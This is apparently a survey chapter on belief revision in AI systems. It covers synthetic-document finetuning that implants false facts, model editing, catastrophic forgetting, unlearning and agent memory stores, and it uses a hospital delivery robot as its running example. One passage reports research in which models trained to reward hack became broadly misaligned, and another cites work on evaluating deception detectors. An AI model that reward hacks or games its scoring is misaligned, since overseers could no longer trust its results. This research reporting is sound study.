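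False beliefs instilled by prompting were not robust. When Slocum and colleagues told models that some of their training was false and that they should reason from first principles, prompted models often went back to the truth. Models trained on documents mostly kept the false belief, except for some of the blatant falsehoods. They also kept it through four rounds of debate with Claude Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B recover the truth, and it changed its answer partway through in at most 10% of cases.

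A standard truth probe classified most claims implanted by prompting or documents as true. This is weak evidence of belief, since prompted models gave up the same claims under pressure. A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and searched its internal representations for any direction that separated false from true, including on a subject left out of the search. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before.

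Several controls suggest that the models weren't just pretending to believe the claims. A model told to pretend that a claim was true gave it up when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. When a false answer would have caused harm, models trained on documents still gave it more often than models told to pretend, for subtle errors and for events from before the end of the training data. Labelling every document as false hardly weakened the more plausible beliefs. Training on chats in which the model was told to pretend did not implant any belief.

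The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one short answer with another, because Slocum and colleagues needed it to install a story. Giving it many rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help, but these results are weak evidence of how well it would change a single fact about door 3. The results for recent events also need caution, because Slocum and colleagues chose surprising true events, so the untrained model already found many of the false versions plausible.

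### Why blatant falsehoods stayed brittle

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict such failures before training by giving the model a choice between the true and false answers and recording the probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 facts, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of success (r² near 0.6).

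A likely reason is that many other facts the model has learned depend on the inverse square law, while few depend on whether a golfer turned down a contract in 2022. Planetary orbits, tides and satellite launches all reflect the law, and the model's training data included many texts about them that the new documents leave unchanged. A question that touches on any of these subjects can bring back the old belief.

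More varied training text changes a model's beliefs more effectively. With the total held at 40,000 documents, using more varied prompts to write them made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirect ones. For one blatant falsehood, training repeatedly on 2,000 documents, with the same total amount of training, cut the belief rate from 80% to 50%. This fits the account of ripple effects above, since varied documents change the model's answers from many starting points, while ROME changes them from one.

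Even deeply implanted beliefs weakened substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. The untrained model was about as easily swayed towards the falsehoods. A robot that had learned the new layout through such training might therefore go back to the old one after retrieving an outdated visitor guide.

### Later tests of implanted beliefs

Other researchers have had less success getting implanted beliefs to affect behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed when they were asked directly, but not in downstream tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which implants beliefs about what training rewards, reports the same problem in its early experiments. These studies concern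 attitudes and incentives, which may be harder to turn into action than an oven temperature. Even so, their results give a builder reason to test the robot's routes as well as its answers.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The model then spoke of it favourably. The failure appeared only when they went on to train the model to reward hack. It became broadly misaligned, which the documents were supposed to prevent. Telling the model during that later training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can add new associations predictably, but that old ones are difficult to override this way, much as Slocum and colleagues found for blatant falsehoods.

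*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on a newer model. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They compared these copies with a single model trained on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked slot in the prompt. They wanted this model to believe any new fact placed in the slot. The robot's belief about door 3 would then be as easy to replace as a note.

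On simple questions about facts it hadn't trained on, the single model's rate of belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The starting figure is low partly because an answer counted only if the model didn't mention the prompt as its source, and the original model nearly always did. Words such as "false" and "wrong" rarely appeared when Sutradhar and Roger read the single model's activations with the Jacobian lens. But the copies trained on one fact each were better at maintaining their beliefs when a user pushed back. Further training to not mention the prompt narrowed some of the gaps, though Sutradhar and Roger warn that this trained the model directly on what they were measuring.

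The copies with a single implanted fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist, while the model with the slot kept most of it. Scores on three standard tests of general ability hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those for the fourth check would have missed the damage. Sutradhar and Roger saw similar trends in belief with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Slocum and colleagues had found that implanted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models, including GPT-4.1. Neither study tested a model released in 2026.

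### What a correct revision would be

All these tests depend on someone knowing what the model ought to believe after the change. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues argued that model editing has no clear standard for deciding this. A new fact can be compatible with many worlds. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same, and an instruction to edit the law doesn't specify which. Many consequences are also only probable, so a benchmark would need to specify how far each related belief should move. The AGM postulates don't settle these questions either.

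Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has beliefs to revise. It may be more like a simulator of many speakers, in which case an edit might change one speaker's opinion or all of them. Ordinary training also doesn't teach a model to treat an edit as new evidence. To illustrate a standard for judging edits, they built an artificial world with known probabilities, trained a small language model on text about it, and compared its edited beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Edits changed the target sentence but left related probabilities far from the ideal reasoner's.

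One reply is that developers don't need to settle what a belief is if they can test the behaviour they care about. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked. On this view, developers need better measures of the tendencies that matter. Slocum and colleagues take a similar approach. They deal with the problem of many worlds by describing the one they want in advance, including whether the year changes length, so that a judge can mark the answers.

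Behavioural tests are enough for deciding whether an implanted belief will hold up in use. They don't establish that the model holds the belief in every setting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an implanted belief is about as hard as checking any other, because the model may still be playing a role or answer differently in another context. Behavioural tests also don't show that a revision was rational. A model could defend the inverse cube law through a long debate and still have drawn the wrong conclusion about the year.

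For door 3, the hospital can supply much of the missing standard. Its knowledge graph and rules entail one set of statements before the change and another after it. A program can list every statement that differs, such as those about which doors lead to ward 6, and turn each into a question for the edited model. It can also generate questions from the statements that stay the same. This gives exact answers for the third and fourth checks, but only for facts that the graph covers. The graph provides no standard for what the model should now say about why the builders moved the ward, or how long visitors will take to get used to the move.

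## Learning new things without losing old beliefs

After the hospital has taught the delivery robot's network about door 3, it will want to teach the network about a new wing, and later about next year's visiting hours. Each round of training changes weights that earlier beliefs also depend on, so the network can lose those beliefs even though nothing in the hospital has made them false. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Adding a fact to a knowledge graph doesn't erase the facts already there, but the robot can lose them in other ways, for instance when a program deletes old notes to save space.

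### How training on one answer damages another

Take a network with only two weights, (1, 0). It answers a question by multiplying the question's key by the weights and adding up the results. "Is door 3 unlocked?" has the key (1, 0), so the answer is 1, meaning yes. The hospital now trains the network to answer 0 to "Is door 4 unlocked?", which has the key (0.8, 0.6). The current answer is 0.8, so training moves the weights along the new key until that error is gone:

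(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

The new question now gets 0.8 × 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.48 = 0, as intended. But the answer about door 3 has fallen from 1 to 0.36, although nobody trained the network on door 3.

The old answer fell by the error that training corrected (0.8) times the overlap between the keys (also 0.8). If the new key had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the old answer would have stayed at 1. Keeping all keys perpendicular isn't a good general solution, however, because overlap also lets a network apply what it learns about one door to another.

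The network did have room for both answers. The weights (1, −1.33) give 1 for door 3 and 0 for door 4, and three kinds of remedy would find them:

- Replay mixes old questions into the new training. If training alternates between the two doors, the remaining error shrinks by 36% each round.
- A penalty on changing important weights holds the first weight at 1, because the old answer depends only on that one. The second weight then does all the moving.
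- An update confined to unused directions, like AlphaEdit's, moves the weights only along (0, 0.6), the part of the new key that doesn't overlap with the old one.

With only two weights, a third independent question leaves no unused direction.

### Replaying old answers

A hospital that bought its robot's language model usually doesn't have the text it was trained on, so it can't replay that text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, instead generated text with a copy of the model saved before the new training, and penalised the model during training for predicting that text differently from the copy. A tiny network trained on four numerical tasks in turn forgot the earlier ones without replay and kept them all with it. The method also prevented almost all forgetting when they taught a small Llama chat model a language for describing computer hardware.

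Replay could do less when a model had little spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights, trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English. A model trained on just 20 tokens per weight improved without that loss. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text because small models cost less to run, so a model that fits on a robot may have little spare capacity.

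Replay with other people's text is less reliable. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), a model trained on clinical guidelines lost an average of 1.9 points on five general tests, and about 1.4 when general web text was added as replay. With more training data, the losses were 4.7 points without replay and about 4.5 with it. Marek and colleagues may have found one reason. In their experiment, ordinary training on substitute text made forgetting worse, while penalizing changes in the model's predictions on the same text nearly eliminated it.

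### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, is the standard penalty method. If wᵢ is a weight, wᵢ* its value after the old task and Fᵢ an estimate of its importance to that task, the method adds

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This worked perfectly for door 3 because the old answer used one weight and ignored the other. Suppose it had used both equally, with the key (0.7, 0.7). Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount would leave the old answer unchanged, but the penalty resists both changes because it scores each weight separately.

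Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, found a similar problem in language models with 8 and 9 billion weights. When the penalty was weak enough for the model to learn new tasks, the model lost about 10% of its score on each task by the end of the series. A penalty strong enough to prevent nearly all of this loss made the model learn much less than it did without one. Protecting the weights that mattered for one task also restricted other tasks' features, 91 to 96% as strongly as the intended ones.

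Their alternative limits changes to the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which reduced that unwanted restriction to between 43% and 61%. One version stores a 197-kilobyte list of features per task, whereas elastic weight consolidation needed 6.5 gigabytes. The method requires a suitable autoencoder already trained for the model.

### Confining the update

Training fewer numbers doesn't necessarily protect old beliefs. LoRA, a popular method, freezes the original weights and trains a small table that it adds to them, but the added table still affects how the model processes every input. Marek and colleagues found that models forgot more with LoRA than when all the weights were trained, as did the Brazilian healthcare study, while earlier work had found that they forgot less.

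Sparse memory finetuning chooses which numbers to change more carefully. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory of a million slots replaces part of one middle layer. Each token reads at most 128 slots. A slot that the new text reads often may also serve general purposes such as grammar, so the method ranks slots by

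(share of the reads in this batch) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and b is how many of them read the slot. With B = 1,000, a slot that every ordinary batch reads scores 0, while for one that only nine batches read, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes only the 500 highest-ranked slots.

Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested them on a separate set of general questions. The score on those questions fell by 89% when the researchers trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse updates. Changing every slot that the models read while processing the new text still caused forgetting, so the ranking matters as well as the memory layer. The sparse method used a different optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), but it still caused less forgetting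 than the others when all three used the same one.

A hospital's model would need such a layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of an existing model with half a billion weights with memory layers, then retrained it briefly to repair the damage. Sparse updates again caused less forgetting than training all the weights, but the best way to rank slots differed between their two tasks.

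The newest comparison suggests that no single remedy prevents forgetting for long. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another, without keeping any old examples. At the end, the model with no remedy answered 1.2% of all the questions correctly. The best single remedy for each dataset averaged 8.1%, and the best overall combination reached 34.9%. That combination used self-generated replay, penalties on changes to weights and predictions, and a form of LoRA that merges each trained adapter into the main weights before starting a new one.

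Replay and merging each made the other more effective. On real trivia questions, their separate gains added up to 13.9 percentage points, but using both raised the score by 46.9. The best combination for those questions still lost half of what it had learned after 44 further tasks. All the methods damaged general abilities such as mathematics. O-LoRA, which steers each new update away from directions that earlier ones used, retained about as many facts as merging and preserved much more general ability on two of the three datasets. The researchers tested each fact only with the exact question used in training.

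### Long series of edits

Each edit to a model may slightly disturb other stored facts. Suppose every edit shifts the value stored for door 3 by 0.02 in a random direction. After 1,000 edits, the typical total shift is 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.63, which may be enough to change the answer. If all the shifts are in the same direction, the total is 20.

Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that models edited one fact at a time gradually lose earlier edits and general abilities, then abruptly collapse. Testing a model after ten edits may therefore not show what will happen after a thousand.

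Some facts are more vulnerable than others when a model learns something new. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught four language models false replacements for known facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and counted how many other answers changed from right to wrong. They call a fact popular if many other facts share its answer. For example, the fact that ward 5 is in a particular building would be popular, since hundreds of rooms are in the same building.

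In all four models, popular facts were more likely to break than rare ones. Updating a popular fact also tended to break more of the other facts, but this effect was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B and noisier in the other three models. These tests used facts one to five links away from the updated fact in a graph, so they don't directly show which unrelated facts break.

Another test used unrelated questions, about entities that appeared in none of the updates. After 100 updates from one benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B gave wrong answers to 89.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Penalising changes to its predictions about 100 popular facts reduced this to 72.1%, compared with 76.4% for random facts and 86.3% for rare ones. Popular facts also gave the best protection in the other three combinations of model and benchmark, which suggests that they share more of the network's mechanisms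 with other facts.

These rates probably don't carry over to gentler training, since a careful developer would never release a model that had lost nine-tenths of its correct answers. Popular facts may also have broken more often because some of the correct answers were guesses. A model that doesn't know where a company is based may guess "United States" and be right, and training can dislodge a guess more easily than a well-learned fact.

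### Embeddings of a growing graph

Training a knowledge-graph embedding on new triples can also make it forget old ones, because many triples share the same vectors. Suppose TransE places door 3 at (0, 0) and ward 5 at (1, 0), with (1, 0) as the shift for "connects". The hospital then opens a wing where door 9 connects to ward 9, and the program starts these two at (0, 2) and (3, 2). The shift is 2 too short to get from door 9 to ward 9. If training on the new triple divides the correction equally among its three vectors, the shift becomes (1.67, 0). Door 3 plus "connects" now misses ward 5 by 0.67, and every other old connection that was exact is off by the same amount.

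The program can avoid this by freezing the old vectors and moving ward 9 to (1, 2). That works for new doors and wards, but if a new fact concerns old ones, such as door 3 now leading to ward 6, at least one old vector has to move. In 2023, Yuanning Cui and colleagues proposed a compromise that penalises changes to trained vectors and places new entities using what the embedding has already learned.

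Because the graph still contains every old triple, the hospital can replay any of them and measure exactly which ones the embedding has lost. It lacks this advantage with a language model. Replaying and measuring take more computation as the graph grows, however, and the reason for training only on the new triples was to save computation.

### How stores of facts and notes lose beliefs

Adding a new fact to a symbolic store doesn't weaken the old ones. But an old fact can become outdated, and if the program keeps both, contradictions accumulate. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a robot that believes door 3 is both locked and unlocked could derive that every other door is locked. Most rule-based programs instead use the first matching fact they find, so the robot's route may depend on the order in which it stored its facts.

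*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) follows one agent's memory for three weeks to illustrate four failures. A user tells the agent twice that a website is due on 15 March, and the agent stores the deadline twice. When the deadline moves to 20 April, the agent adds another entry and leaves the old ones, so a later question may retrieve either date. When the store fills up, the program deletes the deadline because it is old but keeps a note about lunch preferences. The user had asked about the deadline every week, but retrieving an entry did not protect it from deletion.

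Orogat proposes a memory store that keeps a history of each item's values and rechecks dependent items after a change. It would gradually make unused items less prominent instead of deleting them, and each retrieval would make an item harder to remove. Orogat says no existing type of database or agent memory does all of this. A prototype, MemState, shows that the design can be built, though the paper is mainly a proposal.

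Protecting what an agent uses often has a risk of its own. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* suggests a Weibull curve for the fading of memories, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) measures time from the last successful retrieval. In its usual form, the weight of a note after t days without use is

exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where η sets the time scale and κ the shape of the curve. With η = 30 and κ = 1, a note that the robot last used two months ago has a weight of 0.14. A note about which lift to use in a fire, unread for a year, has a weight of about 0.000005. Orogat's design would archive such a note in recoverable form, but that helps only if the robot looks in the archive during a fire. A builder should exempt notes like this from fading.

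### Summaries that get worse

Many agents save space by having a language model summarise their experience. Suppose the robot has one note that door 3 is unlocked during visiting hours and another that porters unlock door 4 at night. A summary such as "The doors to ward 5 are usually unlocked" leaves out the times and door numbers that made both notes useful.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm such summaries do. They used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles with the lessons in its prompt. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

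The damage is different from catastrophic forgetting because the weights never changed. The lessons had become misleading, for example by merging rules for different kinds of puzzle. In a longer test with new puzzles of familiar kinds, Zhang and colleagues restricted what each update could do:

| What the model could do at each update | Later puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
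| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

They call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Banning rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. Early mistakes apparently did much of their harm by influencing later lessons. Rewriting also erases the history an agent needs to answer questions about the past, as Wang and colleagues found.

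The original records performed best here, but an agent can't fit years of them in its prompt. A builder can store them outside the prompt and link each summary to the records behind it, so the agent can check the conditions before it relies on a general statement.

### How someone would notice a loss

A missing belief doesn't announce itself, and each kind of loss needs its own check.

| Loss | How to notice it |
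|---|---|
| Training or editing overwrites an answer | Ask a fixed set of questions before and after each update, and list the answers that became wrong |
| A graph embedding loses a triple | Score all the old triples again |
| A fact becomes stale | Look at the door, or give facts about locks an expiry time |
| Two facts contradict each other | Have a program search for values that exclude each other, such as locked and unlocked |
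| A program deletes a note | Keep a log of deletions and compare it with questions the robot couldn't answer |
| A summary drops a condition | Repeat a task with the original notes and compare the results |
| Retrieval misses a stored note | Find the note by its identifier, then ask a question that it answers |

A failed search can look like deletion to a user. If a porter's note calls door 3 the "north entrance", a search for "door 3" may not return the note even though it is still in the store. Improving the search or adding the door's other name would fix this, but storing the fact again would only add a duplicate.

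When a neural network is tested for forgetting, the result depends on which questions the tester chooses. A hospital that asks its robot only about doors won't notice that the robot has forgotten how to interpret a fire alarm. The hospital should also keep the test questions out of the replay data, because otherwise the test will measure how well the robot remembers those questions instead of how much it has forgotten overall.

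### Forgetting on purpose

Sometimes a hospital wants a belief gone, for instance because a patient has asked it to delete a record. In 1994 Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter defined forgetting as an operation in logic. To forget a statement p, take everything the agent believes, T, write one version with p replaced by "true" and another with p replaced by "false", and join them with "or":

forget(T, p) = T[p = true] ∨ T[p = false]

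Suppose the robot believes that door 3 is unlocked if the night porter is on duty, and that ward 5 is reachable if door 3 is unlocked. To forget the lock, it simplifies these beliefs twice, first assuming that door 3 is unlocked, which leaves "ward 5 is reachable", and then assuming that it is not, which leaves "the porter is not on duty". Joining the two results with "or" gives "ward 5 is reachable or the porter is not on duty", which means that if the porter is on duty, ward 5 is reachable. The robot no longer has any belief about the lock, but it keeps everything its old beliefs entailed about other subjects.

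Forgetting is therefore the wrong way to correct a mistake. If the robot also believes that the porter is on duty, then after forgetting, it will still conclude that ward 5 is reachable, even if door 3 was locked all along. To correct the error, it has to withdraw the belief and check what depended on it. Forgetting can also double the length of the formula with each statement forgotten.

With a formula like this, an inspector can prove that the deletion worked, because the result doesn't mention the lock and so nothing about the lock follows from it. Deleting the stored fact `unlocked(door3)` isn't enough if the robot can derive it again from the porter's rota. The proof covers only this store. Backups, summaries and vector indexes may contain copies, and someone who knows that door 3 is the only way in can still work out that it must be unlocked.

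Removing information from a network's weights is called unlearning. A developer can ensure the information is gone by training a new model without the unwanted data, but this is extremely expensive for a large language model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops outputting the information. Researchers can prove that information has been removed from some simple models, such as linear classifiers, but those proofs don't extend to large language models.

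When a model stops giving an answer, it may still contain the information. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tried to recover facts that editing had supposedly deleted from models. They used rephrased questions and the activations of intermediate layers, and succeeded up to 38% of the time. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues took models that had undergone unlearning and reduced the precision of their weights to four bits, a common way of saving memory. On average, the models then retained 83% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, up from 21%.

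Unlearning can also change the chosen fact but leave related ones in place. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared an editing method with an unlearning method on 13 language models. Editing often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning mostly didn't reach all the related facts it should have. Its unlearning method teaches the model a replacement for the old fact, so the comparison doesn't test whether an attacker could recover the original.

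A hospital can check for failed unlearning by attacking its own model in these ways, including after any compression, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove the information is gone. If the hospital expects to need to delete a patient's record, it should leave the record out of the training data and keep it in a database that the robot consults.

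## Storing many beliefs and choosing a representation

So far the delivery robot has needed only a handful of facts. If a group of hospitals gives all its robots one shared store, it may have to hold millions, covering every door, lift and message for years. As the store grows, three operations become harder: adding beliefs, finding the ones needed for a task, and working out what follows from them. A representation that keeps one of these operations easy can make another much harder.

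### Putting beliefs in

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in logic, including obvious facts such as that nobody can be in two places at once. Yuxi Liu, in a 2025 history of the project, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is nearly $7 per assertion, and more for each hand-written one if programs generated some of them. Seven dollars is a good price for a rule that every robot uses all day, such as that an unlocked connecting door makes a ward reachable, but not for a porter's note that will be out of date within hours.

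A language model can extract triples for a tiny fraction of that price, though the tests on medical abstracts showed that many of them are wrong. Filling a vector index costs even less because nobody has to choose a relation. The program embeds the porter's sentence and stores it, and the sentence isn't interpreted until the robot retrieves it.

### Working out what follows

If the robot only looks up stored facts, the number of facts hardly matters, because a database finds `unlocked(door3)` among a billion facts almost as fast as among a thousand. Reasoning time depends much more on what kinds of statement the builder allows. Description logics are languages for writing ontologies. In most of them, a program can always determine whether one statement follows from others, but how long this can take differs enormously between logics.

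| Language | Example of a statement it allows | Worst-case time to determine what follows |
|---|---|---|
| EL | Every isolation room is a room with some extractor fan | Polynomial |
| ALC, which adds "not", "or" and "only" | Every door is locked or unlocked | Exponential |
| SROIQ, the basis of the web standard OWL 2 | Every ward has at most two exits | At least doubly exponential |
| First-order logic | Almost anything with "every" and "some" | No limit, and the search may never end |

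For 100 statements, a method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of statements takes about a million steps, while one whose running time doubles with each added statement takes about 10³⁰.

Much of the difficulty comes from statements that use "or". If a program receives 30 messages of the form "door A or door B is locked", each about a different pair of doors, it may have to consider 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. A reasoner for EL never has to split cases. It only adds conclusions such as "every X is a Y", and n types allow at most n² of those, so it soon finishes. In 2011 Yevgeny Kazakov and colleagues used the EL reasoner ELK to classify a medical vocabulary of about 300,000 types in seconds.

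These are worst cases, and reasoners for the more expressive languages often finish quickly on real ontologies. But a builder can't tell from an ontology's size whether reasoning over it will be slow. Lenat chose a very expressive language for Cyc, and his engineers found a general theorem prover too slow for it. They came to rely on more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one kind of question. As a result, Cyc may fail to find a proof even when the conclusion does follow.

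### Finding facts in a large graph

Finding facts can take too long even without elaborate reasoning. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, has a query service that stops any query after 60 seconds. Users can combine several conditions in one query, for instance to list hospitals whose architects were born in the same city. Such a query is harder than a lookup because the database may have to build and compare long intermediate lists.

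By 2025 the graph had more than 15 billion triples and ran on Blazegraph, database software that had gone years without active development. In May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the service, moved scholarly articles, about half of the graph, to a separate database. All the facts are still there and readable, but questions that involve both parts are harder to ask because they now require queries that combine the two.

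### Searching vectors approximately

An exact search of a vector index compares the query with every stored vector. For a million notes, each stored as a vector of 1,024 numbers, that takes about a billion multiplications per query. Most large indexes therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only a small part of the index.

One method sorts the vectors into groups in advance and searches only the group whose centre is nearest to the query. Suppose each vector is a single number and two groups have their centres at 2 and 8, so the boundary between them is at 5. For a query at 4.9, the method searches the first group and finds a note at 4.0. The search misses the closest note, at 5.1, because it is in the second group. Searching several groups makes such misses rarer but takes longer.

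HNSW, another popular method, links each vector to some of its near neighbours and adds a sparse upper layer of longer links. The search starts in the upper layer and repeatedly moves to the neighbour closest to the query, then continues in the denser layers below. It can get stuck at a vector that is closer to the query than all its neighbours but not the closest overall.

Builders measure recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds. A recall of 99% is excellent for suggesting similar maintenance reports. It is less suitable for checking locks, because the search may miss the note recording that someone has locked door 3, and the results would not show that a note was missing. The robot should look up a lock's state by the door's identifier, which a database does exactly.

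### Notes that one query can't retrieve together

Even an exact search finds the right documents only if their vectors are near the query's vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), by Orion Weller and colleagues, examines how the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents a query can retrieve together.

Suppose four notes have vectors of equal length in two dimensions, pointing north, east, south and west. A query is also a vector, and the search returns the two notes whose directions are closest to it. These two notes are always next to each other, so no query can return the north and south notes as its top two. With 46 notes around the circle, queries can retrieve at most 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

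Weller and colleagues prove that for any number of dimensions, there are patterns of relevant documents that no set of vectors with that many dimensions can reproduce. They built a dataset, LIMIT, to show the problem in ordinary language. It has 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?", each with two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them. The embedding models they tested placed fewer than 20% of the correct documents in the top 100 results, while a traditional keyword search placed more than 90% there.

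Weller and colleagues found that models did better with more dimensions, and that training on similar questions barely helped. They also let a program choose vectors freely, without having to represent any text, and extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for every pair among about four million documents. LIMIT has far fewer documents, so the theorem can't fully explain the low scores. They also say they could not prove which pattern of relevance is hardest.

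For pairs, in fact, four dimensions are enough in principle. Give each note its own angle t and the vector

x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)

To retrieve the notes at angles a and b, use the score

−(1 − cos(t − a)) × (1 − cos(t − b))

which is zero for those two notes and negative for all others. Multiplied out, it is a constant plus a weighted sum of the four numbers in x(t), so a query vector made of those weights puts the right pair on top. The catch is precision. With 46 evenly spaced notes, the smallest gap between a correct note and a wrong one is about 0.00009, when the wrong note lies between the two correct ones. With 50,000 it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small for the numbers that most indexes store. Extra dimensions give the vectors more room for error, and a model still has to learn from text where to put them.

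If the robot needs facts about two unrelated things, such as door 3 and today's fire drill, it should run a separate query for each.

### How many facts weights can hold

Researchers have estimated how much weights can store by training models on information whose size they know exactly. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented biographies and found that models could store about two bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if it appeared 100 times. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues used random strings and measured about 3.6 bits per weight.

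Specifying one ward out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. At two bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights could in principle hold 1.6 billion such facts, far more than any hospital has, so space is rarely the reason to keep a hospital's facts out of the weights. A stronger reason is that the porter writes his note only once, whereas a model may need to see a fact 1,000 times in training to store it. In addition, nobody can list what the weights contain or delete one item with confidence.

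### Comparing memories in language-model agents

In *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a graph with a flat index while keeping the rest of the system the same. Their flat index has one vector for each past conversation, made from a summary, a list of facts and some keywords. Their graph has a node for each person or thing, with a prose description that grows as new conversations mention it. A search compares the question with these descriptions and then ranks the conversations they came from.

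These are the results on LongMemEval, a question-answering test on long chat histories, when small and large versions of GPT-4o built the memory and answered the questions.

| Measure | Flat index | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from full conversations, shorter histories | 76.0% | 89.2% |
| Correct answers from full conversations, longer histories | 63.8% | 75.4% |
| Correct answers from extracted memories only, shorter histories | 75.2% | 69.0% |
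| Correct answers from extracted memories only, longer histories | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| Time to build, longer histories | 452 minutes | 1,781 minutes |
| Time per search, longer histories | 240 ms | 574 ms |

The graph was better than the flat index at locating the right conversation, but it was a worse replacement for the conversation because its descriptions left out details that the index kept. It also took four times as long to build, though an agent can do that work between conversations.

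The links in the graph probably didn't contribute much, since the best-performing version didn't follow them. In a separate test, following links for one step raised the share of relevant conversations in the top ten from 99.0% to 99.3%. Linking memories only because they were similar made retrieval worse than having no graph. The benefit may come from gathering everything about one person or thing into a single description, which doesn't require a graph.

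A graph also doesn't help if the model that builds it is weak. When a Llama model with eight billion parameters did both jobs, the graph's advantage on the shorter histories shrank from 13.2 percentage points to 0.6. On HaluMem, a benchmark with many changing facts, the graph scored higher than the flat index with the GPT models (63.2% against 56.5%) but lower with Llama (49.4% against 58.6%).

*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that people solve by organising their notes. An agent reads at least 250 messages and then has to reconstruct a family tree, work out who someone's neighbours are after several moves, settle shared expenses or summarise a person's tastes. Every system in this comparison used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

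| Memory | Changing situations | Trees | Accounts | Tastes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text files that the model edits (mem-agent) | 84% | 98% | 16% | 37% | 59% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 29% | 72% | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Short statements linked in a graph (EMem-G) | 36% | 55% | 0% | 14% | 26% |
| Extracted facts plus a graph (Mem0-G) | 0% | 72% | 0% | 17% | 22% |
| Vector search over the messages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 6% |

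Adding a graph to Mem0 didn't improve its score on trees, even though a family tree is a graph. Plain text files scored higher than either version of Mem0. The model could arrange the files to suit the task, while the other systems had fixed formats. Vector search reliably solved the short versions of these tasks but failed on the long ones, where the answer depends on more messages than the search returns.

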